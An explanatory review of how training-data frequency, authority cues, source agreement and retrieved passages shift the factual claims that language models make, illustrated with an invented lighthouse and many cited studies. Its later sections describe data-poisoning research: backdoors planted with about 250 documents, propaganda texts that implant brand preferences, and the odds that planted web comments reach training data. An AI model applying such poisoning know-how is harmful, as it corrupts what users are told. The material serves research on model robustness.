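# How Repetition, Authority, Agreement and Retrieved Text Steer What Language Models Claim

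## What does it mean to steer a model toward a claim?

Steering a large language model toward a claim means raising the probability that the model gives the claim as its answer, whether or not anyone intends this and whether the claim is true or false. A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answer to a factual question depends on the text its developers trained it on and the text it reads when it answers. Both can contain features that make one answer more probable than another: a claim may recur on thousands of pages, an expert may endorse it, several sources may agree on it, or a search result may state it. People use similar features to judge claims when they lack the time or means to check the evidence, and psychologists call these shortcuts credibility heuristics.

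### Training, and the two routes into an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". The choice among plausible continuations is partly random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. The weights store a fact as a tendency to give some continuations a higher probability than others. According to OpenAI, they hold no copies of the training text.

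This objective rewards resemblance to the training text and has no separate term for truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining as density estimation, which produces a "base model" that approximates the distribution of its training text. They prove that a base model would make errors even if its training text had none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

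Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines all three. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses to teach the model to follow instructions. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores responses with a fixed rule. Such a rule can check a sum or a piece of code, but few claims about history or medicine can be checked this way, and a person who prefers one response to another may not know which is true.

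Developers can also resume next-token training later on new text, which researchers call continual pretraining. Data poisoning is the practice of placing documents in the training data to change what the trained model does or says.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Its default answer is the one it gives to a plain question with no supporting text or hint. Text in the context can also steer the model. The context is all the text the model reads when it answers, including the question and any documents supplied with it. This text changes the probabilities for that answer only, without changing the weights.

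Many products fill the context automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which joins models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the design in which a system searches for documents and puts them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it under that name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a retriever turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers and selected the passages that matched the question best. A second model, the generator, read the question joined to a retrieved passage. The probability of an answer was roughly a weighted sum over the passages:

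P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

A passage therefore counts for more if the retriever ranks it highly and it makes the answer likely. Lewis and colleagues could update the system's answers without retraining it by replacing the collection of passages. The model's weights still contributed to the answers, since on one set of questions the system was correct in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

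Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a model's weights and its context lead to different answers, or when two passages in the context disagree. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) study the simplest version, in which a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They also list a third kind, inconsistency within the weights, where a model answers differently when a question is rephrased. Their experiments check whether the model can give the right answer when nothing contradicts it. Some of the smaller models recalled none of the book authors in the test. If such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, it isn't overriding a correct answer it had learned, and much the same is true of claims about an invented disease such as bixonimania.

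### One question, four influences

Suppose the lighthouse on an imaginary headland, Orsby Head, opened in 1874, but an old guidebook gives the year as 1862. Someone asks a language model when the lighthouse opened.

If hundreds of web pages copied the guidebook's error and those pages went into the training data, the default answer may be 1862 even when nothing is added to the question. Or the user may write that a professor of maritime history thinks the answer is 1862. This is an authority cue, a sign of expertise or standing (a title, a citation, academic wording) that adds no evidence for the claim itself. Three web pages in the context may also all give 1862. This is a consensus signal, a sign that several people or sources agree, whether or not they are independent. Finally, a RAG system may retrieve a single page that gives 1862 and place it above the question.

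In practice these influences overlap. A search can return three pages that all took a claim from the guidebook, one of them on a university's website. Experimenters have to separate these influences, and repetition is the hardest to isolate because a claim that many sources support is usually also repeated in the text. Repetition bias is a shift toward a claim because its text is repeated, with no new source or evidence added. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compares it to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before.

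### Measuring a shift

The most direct measure is the change in an answer's probability when one cue is added and everything else stays fixed. Schuster and colleagues put two tables in the context that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, building or other entity, and asked the model to choose between the two values. They recorded the probability of answer A first without sources and then with a source attached to each table:

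shift = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every prompt with the options in both orders. They used fictional entities so that what the models had learned in training could not influence the choice.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the model gives 1862 and 1874 a probability of 0.50 each. Adding the professor's endorsement to the prompt raises 1862 to 0.70 and lowers 1874 to 0.30, a shift of 20 percentage points. Another measure is the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them. The log-likelihood of 1862 minus that of 1874 rises from ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 to ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. The two scales can give quite different impressions of a cue's strength, as further invented cases show.

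| P(1862) before the cue | P(1862) after the cue | Change in percentage points | Change in log-likelihood difference | Higher-scoring year after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | +20 | +0.85 | 1862 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | +1.3 | +0.85 | 1874 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | +18 | +0.77 | 1874 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | +10 | +0.40 | 1862 |

A cue may change the probability that an undecided model assigns to a claim by 20 percentage points, but change a confident model's by little more than one point, even though the log-likelihood difference changes by the same amount in both. A 10-point shift can also reverse which answer a model prefers, even though an 18-point shift in another case does not.

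Real models can also move toward a false claim while still favoring the true one, a change that a test recording only right or wrong would miss. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training several models on text with false capitals, such as Berlin for France. They scored the true and false capitals by average log-likelihood per token, so that longer names would not score lower merely for having more tokens. In one small model, the true capital still scored higher for a group of countries after this training, but the false capital's average deficit had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. In a choice between the two capitals, a deficit of 18.4 gives the false one a probability of about one in a hundred million, while a deficit of 0.15 gives it about 46%.

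A cue in the prompt is simple to add or remove. To do the same for an influence in the training data, researchers can train a second model on matching text in which only the target statements differ. Tian and Rizoiu trained such a truthful model for each poisoned one, and a further truthful model with a different random seed, to measure how much two truthful models differ even without poisoning.

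Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is the coarsest of the usual measures and the easiest to interpret. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a particular kind of person endorsed one of the answers, then measured the change in accuracy. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B scored 0.543 without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 0.381 when the endorsed answer was right and lowered it by 0.356 when the endorsed answer was wrong. The wrong endorsement changed the model's answer on 61% of the questions but lowered accuracy by only 36 points, probably in part because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

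All these measures need closely matched prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the phrasing of the question, irrelevant filler text and the position of the false statement could each change a single model's results by tens of percentage points.

### Stating, rating, citing and acting

Studies often use one outcome as a stand-in for another. A model may state that the lighthouse opened in 1862, rate that claim as true when asked, cite the guidebook as its source, or act on the date, for instance by listing the lighthouse among buildings that predate 1870. Evidence about one of these outcomes is only weak evidence about the others.

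Stating claims and rating them are mathematically linked. Kalai and colleagues turn a base model into a judge of validity by checking whether it gives a sentence more than a threshold probability. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge, so a model can sort true sentences from false ones fairly well and still produce many false ones. That judge uses the model's internal probabilities, and the rating a model gives when asked is a separate measure. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the answers the models chose when those kinds of source disagreed. The two pointed the same way in 139 of 195 comparisons, but in 38 a significant preference reversed.

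There is less work on citing. Schuster and colleagues mention a study by Dai and colleagues (2025) in which political bias in the selection of sources strongly influenced which news articles models cited. A citation need not signal acceptance, since a model can cite a page to contradict it.

The largest gap in these experiments is between what a model states and how it acts. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital and a fixed rule then picks one of eight city cards. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but the false capital's card won only 2.7–21.3% of the games. Part of the gap comes from the game's design, because the rule can correct any single wrong answer. But the gap also appeared in individual questions, where the smallest model favoured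 the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for its truthful counterparts. The reverse also happened. After training on half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the right card to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards were for countries whose true capital it still preferred.

### When a shift is correct

A model that never moved from its default answer would be useless for anything that has changed since its training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs the context to override its weights to name the current champion. They add that models should also withstand false information planted in a prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly concludes, from experiments on different kinds of task, that blindly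 following the context and trusting only the knowledge in the model's weights can both do harm.

How far a model should move depends on how reliable the source is. In the lighthouse example, the model starts with a probability of 0.50 for each year, 1862 and 1874, and then reads a page that gives 1862. If pages of this kind are right seven times in ten and otherwise give the other year, the model should raise its probability for 1862 to 0.70. Three such pages with independent errors would justify about 0.93, but three copies of one page justify no more than 0.70, and any further rise is repetition bias. The lighthouse opened in 1874, so a model that read one page and moved to 0.70 would probably give a false answer even though it used its evidence correctly.

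In Mammen and colleagues' experiment on medical endorsements, each kind of endorser backed the right answer once and a wrong answer once for every question. The physician was therefore no more reliable than the first-year student, and the title carried no information about which answer was right. Outside the experiment, a physician is usually the better guide to a medical question, so a model that gave the title no weight would lose useful information.

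## Does a claim that is common in training data become the default answer?

Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of its training text. Take all the places where the text answers a particular question. If answer i makes up a fraction pᵢ of them and the model gives it a probability of qᵢ, the average loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

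This is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, whether or not the answers are true.

Suppose that half of the web pages that date the lighthouse at Orsby Head give the correct year, 1874. The other half give five different wrong years, each on a tenth of the pages. A model that only copies these frequencies gives 1874 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.1, for an average loss of 1.50. A more truthful model that gave 1874 a probability of 0.9 and each wrong year 0.02 would have a loss of 2.01, so further training would pull it back toward the frequencies. Although half of the pages are wrong, the copying model still ranks 1874 first, with five times the probability of any single wrong year.

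That lead exists only because the errors differ. If all the wrong pages gave 1862, the two years would tie at 0.5. If the wrong pages then grew to 60% of the total, 1862 would win by 0.6 to 0.4, whether the pages were copied from the guidebook in good faith or planted. A system that samples answers in proportion to their probability would give 1862 six times in ten. Under greedy decoding, where the system always picks the most probable continuation, it would give 1862 every time, even though only 60% of the pages gave that year.

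Real models only roughly follow this arithmetic. They fail to store many rare facts, they can work out some answers from general rules, and post-training changes their probabilities.

### How recall rises with frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33% of 300 matched documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained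 some relevant information.

This evidence is correlational, and rare questions might simply be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human annotators on another set of questions, and found that they did best on those with the fewest relevant training documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models had to answer from memory, so the comparison rules out only some kinds of difficulty.

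A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had in C4, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original collection. The two models scored about the same on questions that had few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly.

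So the documents do cause the recall, but deleting a document removes everything in it, including different wordings of the fact, independent reports and supporting details. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether 10,000 copies of one page would teach a model as much as 10,000 separate pages, which we would need to know to measure repetition bias.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that different collections of training text contain much the same facts in similar proportions. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Models from different developers are therefore likely to share many of their gaps, and perhaps many of their errors.

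The researchers estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Recall without search has improved a good deal since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, which tests short factual answers drawn from knowledge stored in a model's parameters, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models have raised average performance but failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

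Recall also begins to follow frequency early in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested saved copies of the open model OLMo-7B from its first training step to step 400,000, by which point it had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. They asked each copy for 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents in which the subject and object of each fact appeared together. After 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the logarithm of a fact's frequency was only weakly correlated with the chance of correct recall. The correlation was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000, so each tenfold increase in frequency goes with a roughly equal rise in recall. Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved afterwards.

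Frequency is a less reliable guide to whether a model will recall an individual fact. Liu and colleagues predicted recall using a single frequency cut-off for each language, such as 108 documents for English. The predictions were right for 82% of the English facts, but the model recalled about 80% of all the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been nearly as accurate. In Spanish, the best cut-off was right for only 60%. Many of the errors were facts that the model recalled even though they appeared rarely in the language being tested. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English. They found this transfer to be limited and mostly confined to relations involving names.

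This study is correlational because nobody varied the document counts. It is a separate question whether a model is also more likely to stick to a frequent fact when the prompt contradicts it. Both studies count only documents that support the correct answer, but even a common fact can appear less often in the training text than an error about it.

### When the correct answer competes with errors

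In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) directly controlled how often correct and incorrect answers appeared in the training data. The main experiment used small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, every wrong solution contained a random mistake. In others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

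In one problem, the expression 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random mistake might give 2x + 11. A false rule that multiplies only the first term inside the brackets would give 2x + 5, and it would produce the same kind of error in every similar problem.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ))

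The sum covers every error that the program generating the mistakes could have produced for that problem, 12 on average. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. The models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, so they favored the correct solution by nine points. Against the consistent false rule they scored 48.8%, partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the score was 49.3%.

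Research on contradictory training data usually compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, which exaggerates a model's preference for truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among 12 errors. Each error gets about 0.04, so the correct answer wins every comparison because it is 12 times as likely as each error, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. The same effect put 1874 first when the wrong pages about the lighthouse disagreed with one another.

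| Model size (parameters) | Share of the correct solution against all possible random errors | Pairs in which the correct solution beat the random error in the text | Share of the correct solution against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise result is 37.4 points above chance, about four times the advantage in the full comparison. In the smaller models, one test shows an advantage and the other does not.

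The smallest models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training text, the smallest model scored only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest of the four. On a second set of problems, each with either a correct or a wrong solution, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters upward and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

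Krestnikov also tested the case in which 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and 40% were correct. The smallest model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72.2% of pairs, and in 90.4% when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule. The pairwise test is fair here because the rule produces only one wrong answer to each problem. Random errors had much less effect, even in larger numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution still received 36.1% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter models, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

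Correct solutions might have an advantage over random errors because of compression, since a model can store one rule that covers all the correct solutions but has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov's attempts to demonstrate this failed. In one, models trained on two false rules per problem type, assigned at random, instead of one. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, which an earlier version of the paper presented as its main evidence for the compression explanation. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the rise came from splitting the errors between two rules. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with claims that the preference for correct solutions appears at every model size and that consistent false rules push the correct solution below chance.

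Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. The correct solution's share was about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against the false rule. It fell to about 44% when the choice of wrong answer depended on a digit visible in the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. That drop might reflect a shift toward errors or only less confidence in the correct answer, which was still more probable than the specific error in the text. A consistent false rule doesn't always remove the correct solution's advantage. When one such rule corrupted only the first multiplication, the correct solution kept a small advantage, 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

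All of these results come from one researcher, Krestnikov, who worked mainly with artificial mathematics and makes no claims about commercial models. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs agreed with the main result. When Krestnikov swapped names consistently in half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan", the models ranked the original paragraph higher in only 45.9–48.7% of comparisons.

Mathematics also favours correct answers because a model can learn the rule behind them. An isolated fact, such as the year a lighthouse opened, has no such rule. The correct year probably has little advantage over wrong ones beyond how often it appears in the training data and the tendency of errors to differ from one another.

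### What training can teach beyond frequency

A model can sometimes predict text better if it takes account of which claims tend to appear together. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax may be more likely than other pages to say that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

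They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, the chance that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. But the labels describe how an article presents an event, so if an article accurately reports that two countries did not sign a treaty, the signing counts as a "false" event. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

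To work out what a model could gain from such clustering, Ravfogel and colleagues created artificial texts with two statements each. In a fraction ρ of the texts both statements were true, and in the rest both were random. A model that ignores the first statement can give the true completion of the second a probability of only about ρ. If it instead checks the first statement against the facts it has memorised, it can be confident after a true statement and spread its probability widely after a false one. When there are very many possible completions, this reduces the average loss by

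H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit per text when half of the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A very small model still learned to do this when 99% of its training texts were true, though slowly. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It developed a linear truth encoding, meaning a single flat boundary could separate its internal representations of true and false texts, only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, it began to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a false statement.

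Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, behaves similarly. In a test about which languages people speak, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable when the question followed two false sentences than when it followed true ones. A linear classifier also separated true from false statements in the model's middle and final layers with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. This suggests that this encoding of truth affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show that Llama developed it in the same way as the small model.

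In the artificial texts, the "true" completion is the one that appears most often with its subject. An encoding learned this way would not correct a popular error. If most pages dated the lighthouse to 1862, a page that gave 1874 would look unreliable, even if 1874 were correct.

Models may also learn which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is likely to be more useful for predicting other text than a post on the forum 4chan. They tested the idea on the open model Pythia-2.8B, using two random six-character strings to represent the sources.

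In the first stage, the model trained on definitions that linked made-up aliases to famous people (for example, "xyz" means Cleopatra), along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition had one of two tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but without questions or answers. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag, even though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds equally well.

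The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also stronger when the tag had more reliably signaled agreement in the first stage. In one test, contrary to the explanation, the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, and the model did better with definitions that carried a new tag than with those that carried the reliable one.

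Reliability in this experiment means agreement with other training text. A source that repeats common errors could therefore gain as much influence as a correct one. The old guidebook's date of 1862 might become more persuasive because its dates for other lighthouses are right.

### Common misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are a more realistic test of whether common false claims become default answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer incorrectly because of a false belief, on subjects from health and law to superstition. The paper calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if a model gives it because it is likely in the training text.

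The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Frequency matching would predict this pattern, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the superstitions.

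Awkward wording could also have confused the larger models, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. The case for imitation is indirect, because it rests on these patterns and not on a count of how often each misconception appears in the training text. The researchers also wrote the questions to expose this weakness, and they selected 437 of them by discarding ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% figure doesn't describe how GPT-3 handled ordinary questions.

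Later models did not follow this pattern. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), the TruthfulQA team reported that the most capable models now often got the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two answer choices. Chat models also scored well above base models with similar general abilities, which the team took as a sign that post-training makes models substantially more truthful. A misconception that is common in training text therefore need not be a released model's default answer.

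Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because larger base models had also begun to do better than smaller ones, possibly because many pages repeat a myth to correct it and a more capable model may learn the correction better. The TruthfulQA questions have also been public since 2021, and the team notes that developers may use them, or questions like them, when designing post-training.

TruthfulQA scores should be treated with some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but it has a similar weakness. *Judging by the cover* (2026) tested it with a classifier that uses only six features of the wording, such as an answer's length and whether it begins with a negation. True answers begin with a negation 25%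 of the time, compared with 6% for false ones. The classifier picked the true answer in 68.9% of cases, which is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026.

This doesn't prove that the models use the same shortcut. The TruthfulQA team found that nearly all models did better with two choices than with the original longer lists, although the longer lists contained more clues of this kind. *Judging by the cover* also reduced the test from 790 pairs of answers to 476, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing. The rankings of 14 open models on the reduced and full tests had a correlation of 0.915, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single score.

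## How much planted text does it take to change what a model states?

The amount of planted text can be measured as the number of false documents, their share of all the training text, or their share of the text on their subject. Suppose a model's training data includes 250 web pages that wrongly date the Orsby Head lighthouse to 1862. In a collection of billions of pages, they are a tiny share of the total. If the data also holds 50 pages with the correct year, five in every six pages on the subject are false, but if it holds 50,000, only about one in 200 is. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments on planted text arises because they vary different measures.

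Several experiments suggest that the absolute number of planted texts matters a good deal. If a model simply copied the frequencies of its training text, only the planted texts' share of the training text on the subject would matter.

### Overwriting 52 known facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as the tiger being the fastest animal instead of the cheetah, or gold having atomic number 78 instead of 79. The texts imitated encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, social media and academic writing, and the researchers varied the fraction of texts that gave the false version.

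When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half was false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of it was, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upward, which overstates the detailed results. Another 25–35% of answers were ambiguous, matching neither version, and this share barely changed with the amount of false text, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. With evenly split text, correct answers were at least about as common as false ones, probably because the models had already learned the facts in their original training.

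Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after long stretches without change. With entirely false text, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At the stated batch size, that is at most about a million tokens, although the paper gives a figure of roughly 100,000. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold, and then takes over. But a steady decline can also look like a sudden flip if the test records only which answer is ahead. If the correct answer leads by 3 in log-likelihood and loses 0.5 every hundred steps, the test will show no change for 600 steps and then a reversal.

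The researchers also looked at where in the model the false answer took the lead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters has 36. The logit lens method turns the model's internal state after any layer into the scores the model would give each answer if it stopped there. In the models with at least half false text, the damage was mostly in layers 25 to 36. For the cheetah question, the correct answer stayed ahead until layer 26.

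Replacing a layer's state at the end of the question with the corresponding state from the unaltered model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked best near the last layers, and less well the more strongly the model preferred the false answer. Some of the late-layer effect is to be expected, because replacing a state so close to the output comes close to copying the unaltered model's answer. The result therefore does not establish that the correct fact survives in the earlier layers and only the final choice has changed.

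The training text was also very unlike a real corpus. At four texts per step, 12,000 steps used 48,000 texts, roughly 900 for each fact, with none on any other subject. Such narrow training seems to have done damage of its own. In the first 300 steps, a model asked to justify a false answer gave coherent reasons, for example that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the justifications broke down into loops and fragments.

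The number of false texts per fact rose with their share, from about 90 at 10% to about 460 at 50%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

### A fixed number of documents

To separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training text, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted the same number of documents in training collections of very different sizes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the text. The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. A behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a backdoor.

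The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this more than twentyfold difference had little effect on the outcome. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The pattern also held when they planted examples in a chat model's fine-tuning data.

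Neither backdoor was a claim about the world, which limits how far the result applies to factual claims. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so almost nothing in the clean data trains the model to respond to it differently. Adding more clean text dilutes the planted documents without contradicting them. But if the planted text named a false capital of France, pages that mention Paris would contradict it, and a larger collection would contain more of those pages.

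The finding should therefore apply best to subjects on which the training data has little or nothing, such as an invented disease or a minor lighthouse, because 250 pages could be most of the training text about them. It is much weaker evidence that 250 pages could change a model's answer to a question that thousands of other pages answer correctly.

A backdoor can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had distributed the planted examples.

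### Planted preferences without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions instead of a triggered behaviour. Their texts favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, for reasons like comfort or safety. They trained models of five sizes from scratch and tested them on statements kept out of the training data. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

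Graf and colleagues set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the share and the model's size give an approximate number of planted tokens. The table lists some of their results in order of that number. The last two columns give the increase, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning.

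| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approximate) | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
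| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At a share of 0.001%, the increase before tuning ranged from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Models that read similar numbers of planted tokens had similar increases, even when the shares differed tenfold, and the effect levelled off at around 20 points after a few million tokens. So the number of planted tokens seems to predict the effect better than their share does here too, without any trigger. However, larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some of the effect of dilution. Ordinary web text also rarely argues that Renault is better than Citroën, so little of it directly contradicted the planted opinions.

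Each run drew on only 40 short planted texts, so adding more planted text meant repeating the same texts more often. The increases in the table are therefore almost entirely due to repetition bias in pretraining.

Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its increase, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The tuning examples contained no planted text or corrections. This suggests that a developer could release a model that shows little trace of a preference its base version had clearly learned, although the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

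Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely planted text is to reach the training data in the first place. They looked at public comment sections, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

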